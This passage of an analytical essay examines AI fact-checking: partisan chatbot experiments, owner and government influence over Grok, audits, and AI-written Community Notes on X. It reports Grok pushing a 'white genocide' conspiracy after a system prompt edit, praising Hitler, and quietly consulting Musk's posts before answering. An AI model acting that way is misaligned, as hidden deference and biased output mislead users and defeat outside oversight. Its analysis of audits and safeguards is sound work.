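University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. In two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, AI did better than human fact-checkers mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source. Those experiments used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, while Hegemann's are recent. Hegemann also cites a 2020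 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. Conservatives may have become more receptive to AI since then, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a good explanation for such mixed results in *When an AI Says It Is False*. They showed 291 Americans simulated posts that either an AI or a human fact-checker had flagged as false. The flag pointed to contradicting evidence or suspicious wording, or gave no reason. On average, people trusted the AI and the humans about equally because they held two opposing beliefs about the AI that cancelled out.

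A reader can easily believe both that a machine is more objective and precise than a person and that it lacks human judgment. A machine has no party to support, and most machines people know do the same thing every time. But judging whether a witness is reliable or a post is a joke seems to require experience of other people. Similarly, someone might trust a speed camera to treat all drivers alike but not want it to decide who caused a crash.

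Readers doubted AI's judgment more often when a flag cited evidence than when it was based on wording, even though they understood the evidence-based flag better. This is a problem for platforms, because the more useful explanation also reminds readers of what they think machines do badly. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that AI can be much better than people at sifting evidence from many sources, despite the public's doubts. Work like that done by Caulfield's agent supports his claim.

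The belief that AI is fair is also poorly supported. A model may apply the same procedure to everyone, but people chose its training data, its instructions and the sources it searches. Readers who defer to the model because they think it is neutral may unknowingly be deferring to those people.

Involving people might ease doubts about AI's judgment. Sundar told Penn State that people and AI would ideally work together, but that people can't always step in to check the evidence, so some fact-checking will have to be fully automatic.

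### Checkers with a political lean

If readers distrust a fact-checker from the other side, a partisan bot should persuade only its own supporters. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with 705 Americans and two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The left-leaning bot searched outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the right-leaning bot used outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each bot also had instructions to express its side's principles. Participants weren't told outright that the bots were partisan, but they saw examples of the outlets, and most recognised the lean.

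Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a bot about each headline, then rated the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used one bot for four headlines and the other for the remaining four. In the second, 293 people chose a bot and kept it throughout. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | Both bots in turn | One chosen bot |
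|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People moved towards the bot's verdict whether or not they shared its politics. The bot's perceived lean clearly mattered only for true headlines that suited the other side. A bot that seemed politically distant raised trust in those headlines less than one that seemed moderate.

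Accuracy mattered much more. Based on the first experiment's figures, a bot that called 90% of true headlines true and the rest false would raise trust in them by 0.74 points on average (0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96). At 80%, the gain would be 0.55 points, about a quarter less. The actual bots differed by less than that, with the left bot correctly judging 88% to 91% of true headlines and the right bot 80% to 86%.

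Both bots were partisan in their tone and sources, but they also had to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. The experiment therefore shows that people will accept a mostly accurate verdict from a checker with different politics. It didn't test bots that change their verdicts to protect their own side. It also had no group that rated the headlines twice without talking to a bot, so some of the change in ratings may come from people reconsidering the headlines.

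In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested AI verdicts on partisan fake news with 682 Americans. When a false story suited the reader's politics, the verdict was more convincing if the AI cited a source from the reader's own side. A platform could use this honestly by citing a conservative newspaper that has debunked a conservative rumour. But if another source has better evidence, choosing the friendlier one would mean giving readers weaker evidence in order to persuade them.

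### What an owner can change

Grok's history in 2025 shows how quickly an AI's answers can change and how hard it is for outsiders to know why.

- In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.
- On 14 May, somebody edited Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised modification, as The Decoder (2025) reported.
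- In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. An expert quoted by PolitiFact compared the problem to turning a dial towards "politically incorrect".

xAI says that it did not authorise the changes in February and May. Even if so, one person with access was able to change answers for everyone, and in May that person got around the company's existing review process.

Musk has also publicly objected to particular answers. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false" and said he was working on it, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk blasts his own AI tool Grok*. Soon after, Grok cited Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, and the magazine Rolling Stone in an answer about a popular conservative account. Futurism reports that Musk replied to Grok, "Your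 sourcing is terrible", and promised that an update would come that week.

Media Matters is a partisan group, so it is reasonable to treat its claims with care. But Musk has targeted it in several lawsuits, as Arab News notes, and Grok had already named him as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, according to Social Media Today. An owner with those interests should not decide which sources a fact-checker may use. A written rule that applied equally to partisan sources on the left and right would be much easier to defend than an update made after an answer the owner disliked.

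An owner may influence an AI's verdicts without giving an order. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Simon Willison found Grok looked up Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions.

Musk's control has limits, though. Months after these complaints, Grok told conservatives that Renee Good had not been trying to run over the agent who shot her. A few famous answers don't show how far the updates shifted Grok's fact-checks in general. Renault, Mosleh and Rand's data cover most of 2025, so researchers could look for sudden changes in Grok's verdicts around the dates of known updates.

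Owners can also influence the evidence that other checkers find. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its model. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its articles with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia neutrally reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia starts by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". That description may be fair, but it changes the tone. Early studies place Grokipedia's framing further to the right than Wikipedia's. By March 2026, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times. A rival's fact-checker could therefore repeat xAI's framing even though xAI doesn't control that rival.

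### Pressure from governments

Governments sometimes press companies to correct falsehoods. In August 2024, five American states sent Musk an open letter urging him to fix Grok after it spread misinformation about the coming presidential election (Space War, *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say*, 2024). The states could only ask, but courts can apply legal pressure, as in the May 2026 Munich ruling that held Google responsible for false statements by its AI.

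People who criticise what platforms publish also face pressure. In September 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has published research on Grok's images, said the American government was stepping up efforts to penalise its founder, Imran Ahmed, according to Newsroom America. This is the group's own account, and the group doesn't label posts, but fact-checkers who see the government pursue a critic of platforms may become more cautious. Political pressure in the United States partly explains the platforms' retreat from human fact-checkers, according to He, Horne and Nevo.

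AI verdicts make both kinds of pressure more effective. A government that wanted softer verdicts from dozens of newsrooms would have to pressure each one, and some journalists would refuse or tell the public. If a single AI model issued the verdicts, the government would have to persuade only one company, and only a few employees would need to know.

Platforms still need to hear from officials, who know when the polls close and how votes are counted. A sensible rule would let governments submit evidence but not request verdicts, and would require the platform to publish everything they send. Readers could then see whether a verdict changed because of new evidence or pressure from a minister.

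### Published rules and outside audits

After the May 2025 incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review every change to them and monitor its answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot an instruction to ignore certain sources, but it doesn't reveal everything that influences the answers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints the original prompt for Grok 4, in which xAI told the model to "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when users tried to force a partisan answer. That instruction gave readers no sign that Grok was consulting Musk's posts.

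Community Notes is easier to inspect than a language model. Wack and Warren examined its public code in August 2026 and found the setting that prevents notes from appearing if they vouch for accurate posts. This kind of audit works because the scoring program follows rules that people wrote. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, so auditors mostly have to test its answers.

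In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated AI answers to 200 prompts taken from Reddit users. The paper measures neutrality by approval from both sides. Every model except Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives. Approval also fell when the prompts were politically charged, so auditors should include angry questions as well as polite ones.

This is a good way to test answers about policy but not fact-checks. If one party's supporters believe a false rumour about a rigged count, the correct verdict will please one side more than the other. Training a checker to balance approval could therefore make its verdicts vague. For factual claims, an auditor would do better to check whether the AI treats Republicans and Democrats alike when they make the same kind of error.

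Audits also need to be repeated, because a model can change overnight. Indicator already runs a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests to Grok, with Grok's typical reply and any Community Notes. The dashboard makes odd verdicts easier to notice, but its posts keep changing. Testing a fixed set of claims every day, through the version that readers use, would show much more clearly whether an update had changed the verdicts.

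### Several checkers at once

Platforms could reduce an owner's power by showing verdicts from several companies. If Grok and Perplexity contradict each other, a reader at least learns that the question isn't settled. A stricter platform could show a verdict only when both agree. That rule would leave 47.4% of the posts in Renault, Mosleh and Rand's study without a verdict.

The benefit depends on how often the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each rate claims true or false and are right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of claims and both are wrong on 4%, so about 94% of the verdicts they agree on are correct. If half of each checker's mistakes are shared, both are right on 70% and both are wrong on 10%, so only 87.5% of the verdicts they agree on are correct.

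Checkers that search the same web pages will share some mistakes. During the war between Israel and Iran, a false rumour spread that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. NewsGuard found that Grok and Perplexity both told users it was true, according to Arab News. Their owners have different politics, but that didn't prevent the error because it could happen without either owner interfering.

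### Labels that users choose

Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, gives users more control over moderation. Outside groups can run labelling services, and users decide which to follow and whether a label should hide a post, add a warning or do nothing. Bluesky still applies its own basic moderation to everyone. A similar system for AI verdicts would let a reader follow a newspaper's checker, a university's or none.

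Letting readers choose which services' verdicts they see answers much of the moral objection to verdicts, because they have asked for them. It also makes it harder for an owner or a government to change all the verdicts at once, and readers can leave a service that starts protecting a politician.

People may choose checkers that flatter their views, yet still accept those checkers' corrections. In He, Horne and Nevo's second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. When their chosen bot corrected false headlines, these people lost at least as much trust in the headlines as people who had used both bots. Political loyalty wasn't the only consideration, since more than a third of conservatives and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning bot.

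A checker that readers find congenial can therefore do some good if it is accurate. But the most popular services might be those that never contradict their followers. In the second experiment, a correct verdict on a false headline lowered trust in the headline by 0.85 points on a five-point scale, while a wrong verdict raised it by 0.27. A reader who switches from an honest checker to a flattering one could end up trusting the same false headline by over a point more.

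A platform could discourage services from flattering one political side by testing them all on the same claims and publishing each one's scores next to its name, with separate figures for claims that favour the left and the right. Any service that flattered one side would then have visibly lopsided scores. But somebody would have to choose the test claims and decide the right answers, which recreates, on a smaller scale, the problem that letting users choose a service was meant to solve.

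Many people would never open the menu and would get the platform's default, so the company would still be choosing a checker for most of its users. It could instead show verdicts only to people who had picked a service, but those who most need a checker might never pick one, just as they might never press an optional "see the evidence" button.

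## Whether human approval keeps pace

Readers who never choose a checker could still have other people check the AI for them. On X, volunteers already rate every AI note before the public can see it. This protects readers only if the volunteers can keep up with the AI notes and notice when one is wrong.

### A trial on live posts

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X, which submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers to compare these with the 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. A Grok model researched each post, then GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether it needed a note and wrote it. GPT-5 mini wrote none for about 36% of posts, mostly because it predicted that readers wouldn't find them misleading.

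The volunteers rated AI-written notes more highly than the others, even though X's labels showed them which notes were AI-written. The table gives the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful".

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI's lead was about half as large among right-leaning raters as among the others. Yet X published 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones.

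Li and Bakker attribute much of this to timing. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. When a post received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes are visible for longer, so the median human note collected 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

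To see how much timing mattered, Li and Bakker repeated the comparison on notes with similar exposure.

| Notes compared | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other on the same post | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant, so exposure probably explains most of the gap. But neither row is conclusive. Only 42% of the AI notes and 64% of the human ones had 30 ratings, and the posts they appeared on may be unusual. The last row covers just 405 notes.

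Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the 0.40 a note needs for publication.

Some of their other comparisons are less favorable to the AI. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. When each post counted equally, the AI note had the higher score on X in only 46.4% of comparisons, though timing affects those scores too. Raters probably found the AI notes about as good as human notes on the same posts, and perhaps slightly better. Equal quality would still matter, because an AI writer can produce far more notes than any volunteer.

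### A helpful rating doesn't make a note true

Li and Bakker measured how volunteers rated the notes but didn't check whether the notes were accurate. The reasons raters ticked suggest that style and sourcing account for much of the AI's advantage. On posts with both kinds of note, people who found a note at least somewhat helpful said it had good sources 58.2% of the time for AI notes and 51.2% for human notes. Critics were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3% for human notes), but they called the two kinds incorrect about equally often (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes).

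Fewer raters criticized the AI notes, so a smaller share of all ratings on those notes called them incorrect. That is mildly reassuring, but a volunteer who ticks "good sources" may not have opened the sources. A calm tone and a link to Reuters make a note easier to accept even when it gets the article wrong.

Critics were also more likely to say that AI notes weren't needed (36.6%, against 25.7% for human notes), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Volunteers can usually tell when a post is a joke, an ability the model lacks.

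Raters also catch some factual errors. The Columbia Journalism Review found AI drafts with obvious mistakes, including one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen", and raters had rejected all of them. Miller and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which 97% of the Community Notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that research predates the AI writers. X could get a current figure by having professional fact-checkers review a random sample of published notes without knowing which ones AI wrote.

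### How many notes AI writes

AI's share of the notes on X grew so quickly in 2026 that counts made a few months apart seem to contradict each other. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that the leading account had submitted 1,143 notes since the start of September. The account was Zesty Walnut Grackle, the bot that wrote and later corrected the mistaken note about the Boston protest video. A few months after that report, Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* predicted that AI would write half of all published notes by December 2026, but AI reached that share in May.

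| Who counted | Period | What they counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | All notes written | 7.4% |
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | Published notes | 13.9% |
| Indicator | Early 2026 | Published notes, average over a week | 22.9% |
| Indicator | First three weeks of May 2026 | Published notes by eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
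| Miller and colleagues | 2 to 29 June 2026 | All notes written, X's own AI writer only | 41% |
| Miller and colleagues | 2 to 29 June 2026 | Published notes, X's own AI writer only | 52% |

R Street's figures are low because they cover 423,915 notes from seven months in which AI output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. The last four rows describe the system after it had changed a great deal. AI's share of notes published is also higher than its share of notes written, because raters approve AI notes more often than the average human note.

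R Street found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, which seems to conflict with Li and Bakker's trial, where X published a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones. The results differ mainly because the studies counted different human notes. R Street counted all of them, including notes on obscure posts that hardly anyone rated. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that enough users had flagged to make them eligible for AI notes, and X published 18.02% of those, about twice the rate for human notes in general. AI writers therefore look much better than people in R Street's figures partly because they write about posts whose notes are more likely to be published.

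### Whether people are writing less

In 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month, according to Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk*. When X announced AI writers in 2025, Indicator suggested that a sustained decline in Community Notes was part of the reason. R Street, however, found that human output held steady at roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month and concluded that AI was adding to human work, not displacing it. Both can be right, because R Street's data begin in September 2025 and would miss an earlier fall. Those data also end before AI wrote half of published notes.

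Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes published each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026, and that X's own AI writer accounted for 52% of published notes in June. For every 100 notes published daily at the start of that period, there were 186 at the end. If the AI writer's share was the same in September as in June, about 89 of those 186 came from everyone else, including the other AI writers. On this rough estimate, people were getting at least a tenth fewer notes published than before the AI writers arrived, although readers saw nearly twice as many notes overall.

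That doesn't necessarily mean people wrote less, since raters may have given their attention to other notes instead. Either way, readers have gained from the change so far, but the system now depends more on AI.

Losing the remaining human writers would leave some posts without notes. In June, 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI note. Li and Bakker's AI writer skipped some posts because it couldn't find enough evidence, and people later wrote notes on 45% of them, including 94% of the skipped sports posts. People may recognise an old match from the kit or the stadium when an AI that searches for text finds nothing.

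### Too few ratings

Most notes never receive a final decision. Among those that did, R Street found that raters approved 88.8% of the notes written by AI and 68.5% of those written by people. Combined with the publication rates, these figures imply that only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes got a decision. R Street treats the 88.8% as a measure of quality, but that figure excludes notes that stalled because raters on the left and right disagreed about them, which are often the notes that matter most in an election.

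AI writers have helped the volunteers keep up by needing fewer ratings for each published note. R Street calculated that each published AI note took 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each published human note. In June, X's own AI writer received 22% of all ratings and produced 52% of published notes, nearly four times as many notes per rating as all other writers combined.

Some of this efficiency comes from withdrawing notes that are doing badly. X's writer checks the incoming ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings if a model predicts that it will fail. This saves volunteers from rating notes that are unlikely to succeed. But three early raters may all share the same politics, so the writer could delete a sound correction before anyone else sees it. The model accounts for raters' viewpoints, which should reduce this risk, and it becomes more accurate as ratings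 accumulate.

The writer also saves ratings by skipping posts that are unlikely to get a published note. That makes sense for posts with few readers, but it is a poor reason to ignore a popular political falsehood. AI writers still write notes on politics, though, and R Street found that X published 15.8% of them, compared with 5.7% of political notes by people.

### Delay

Faster writing does little to shorten the wait for a note. R Street found that the median time from submission to a decision was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AI writers must also wait for X to offer them the post. In June, half of the posts in the widest feed were more than three hours old when AI writers received them. In the narrowest feed, where a post needs the most user requests to appear, the median age was about ten hours.

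The two medians add up to roughly nine hours for a post from the widest feed. Even an AI that wrote its note instantly would save only a small part of that. Wack and Warren found a similar median of 7.3 hours until a note was visible, though they started counting from the first question to Grok.

X can reduce the delay without removing the volunteers by offering posts to AI writers sooner and by asking more people to rate urgent notes. It already offers posts sooner in the widest feed, where a tenth of them arrive within nine minutes. Offering posts sooner will fill the queue faster unless the number of raters keeps pace.

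### Which falsehoods get a note

NewsGuard found that 93.1% of false claims about the 2026 midterms went unflagged, which is the starkest evidence on coverage. The Straits Times reports that only 13 of the posts NewsGuard identified had a note. If those 13 make up the other 6.9%, the sample contained about 188 posts. At least four of the false claims came from Elon Musk, and none of those had a note. NewsGuard looked for prominent falsehoods on a subject that divides raters, so the result can't be applied to X as a whole. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that the news agency AFP, which reported the finding, didn't explain how NewsGuard had calculated it.

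Two years earlier, before AI note writers existed, a report covered in *X's crowd-sourced 'Community Notes' fact checks fail to address flood* (Ortutay, 2024) found no accurate note on 209 of 283 misleading election posts (74%). Different people chose the two samples in different ways, so they don't prove that coverage has worsened. But there is no sign in them that a surge in AI notes has solved the problem for elections.

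Meta's notes are harder to assess because Meta releases less data. They covered 3% of the Instagram posts that AFP fact-checked, but those posts were one newsroom's selection, so volunteers could be correcting plenty of others. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, found that some of the notes during the midterms were on politicians' posts. This is an advantage over Meta's old programme, which exempted politicians from fact-checking.

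### Fifty-one corrections that nobody saw

More ratings wouldn't have helped the notes on the Los Angeles ballot rumour. The rumour was that a batch of 24,000 votes included none for Spencer Pratt. In fact, the Associated Press feed added the votes for one group of candidates sixty seconds before those for Pratt's group, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. County records showed this, and the Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in Los Angeles called the claim false.

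DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, examined 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together, the posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one notes debunked the claim and eight defended it. AI wrote 13 of the notes on its own. X published none of the 60, and nearly all had plenty of ratings, but raters on the two sides didn't agree.

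DiResta concludes that party loyalty can veto a basic fact-check. It did in this case, but it also blocked the eight notes that endorsed the rumour and a bad AI draft. In that draft, X's collaborative-note tool confirmed that the screenshot was genuine and wrote that Pratt had received no additional votes in the batch. The tool later corrected the note, but if X had simply lowered its threshold, readers might have seen the first version under a post with millions of views.

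A better remedy might be to not wait for agreement on some claims. When a post disputes a vote total, for example, X could immediately link to the county's results page. X itself would then be choosing the source, but a link to the official count is much easier to defend than a company's verdict on whether somebody rigged it.

DiResta's own AI writer had the same problem in October, and official websites also blocked it. When the bot could open those sites, claims about polling hours or identification rules were fairly easy to check, but rumours about very recent events were much harder. It could read officials' explanations on X only if DiResta paid for access.

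Miller and colleagues report that X's own writer has full access to public posts on X for its research. Outside developers must pay X for similar access, so they compete at a disadvantage even though the same submission rules apply to both.

Officials could make their answers easier to find by publishing short explanations on pages that bots can read. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran a Rumor Control site that answered viral claims about the election quickly and clearly. DiResta thinks it worked because the agency had the staff to write the answers and direct contact with local officials. Trump fired CISA's director, Chris Krebs. If the states ran a similar site, a president who disliked it would have less power over it. The site would also help human note writers.

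### Whether the approval is independent

In May 2026 Indicator described the eight leading bots as anonymous and said that power over notes was shifting to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October DiResta reported that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. The two groups of accounts probably overlap a good deal, since X's writer produced 52% of published notes only weeks after the eight bots had produced 50.3%. So for months, many readers could have thought that outsiders wrote X's notes. X has since published the writer's code and a list of its accounts.

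Volunteers still have real power over these notes. No employee can publish a note just by having the AI write it. In June, X's AI writer submitted notes on posts from its main feeds, and volunteers approved a note on only about 8% to 11% of those posts.

A high rejection rate doesn't prove that people are catching errors. Suppose AI writers submit 1,000 notes, of which 100 are wrong. If raters approve 20% of the accurate notes and 2% of the wrong ones, X publishes 180 accurate notes and two wrong ones, so about 1% of published notes are wrong. If raters approve 20% of both kinds, X publishes 180 accurate notes and 20 wrong ones, so 10% are wrong, the same share as in the drafts. Raters reject roughly 80% of the drafts in both cases.

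The second outcome becomes more likely if raters check an AI's note by asking the same AI. Some note writers already rely on Grok. Li and Bakker found that 2.6% of human-written notes cited a Grok page, and one note on the Pratt rumour, which raters rejected, offered only Grok's judgment that the post was correct. If a rater asks Grok about a note that Grok wrote, a mistake in the model's sources or training may both produce a false note and lead the rater to approve it. X could reduce this risk by asking raters to open the cited page before voting, though it would then get fewer ratings.

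X also influences which notes volunteers get to approve. Its models choose which posts get a draft note, predict how people will rate it and withdraw notes that seem likely to fail. Each step responds to the volunteers' preferences, which is a fair defence of the design, but together the steps leave volunteers voting mostly on notes that X expects them to like. People can still write their own, although in June 42% of the posts with a published note had no note proposed by a person.

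Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and felt no need for another. That may often be true, but X's AI writer submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it competed with others, so people may also have stopped looking for evidence once they saw a plausible note. Others may never have seen the post. X could test these explanations by hiding AI notes from a random group of contributors for an hour and counting how many write their own.

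Approval would be more independent if some of the people voting had also investigated the claim. AI could help them investigate without writing the note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which people's own notes improved most when an AI argued with them. A volunteer who had to answer those objections would know more about the claim than one who had only rated a note "helpful".
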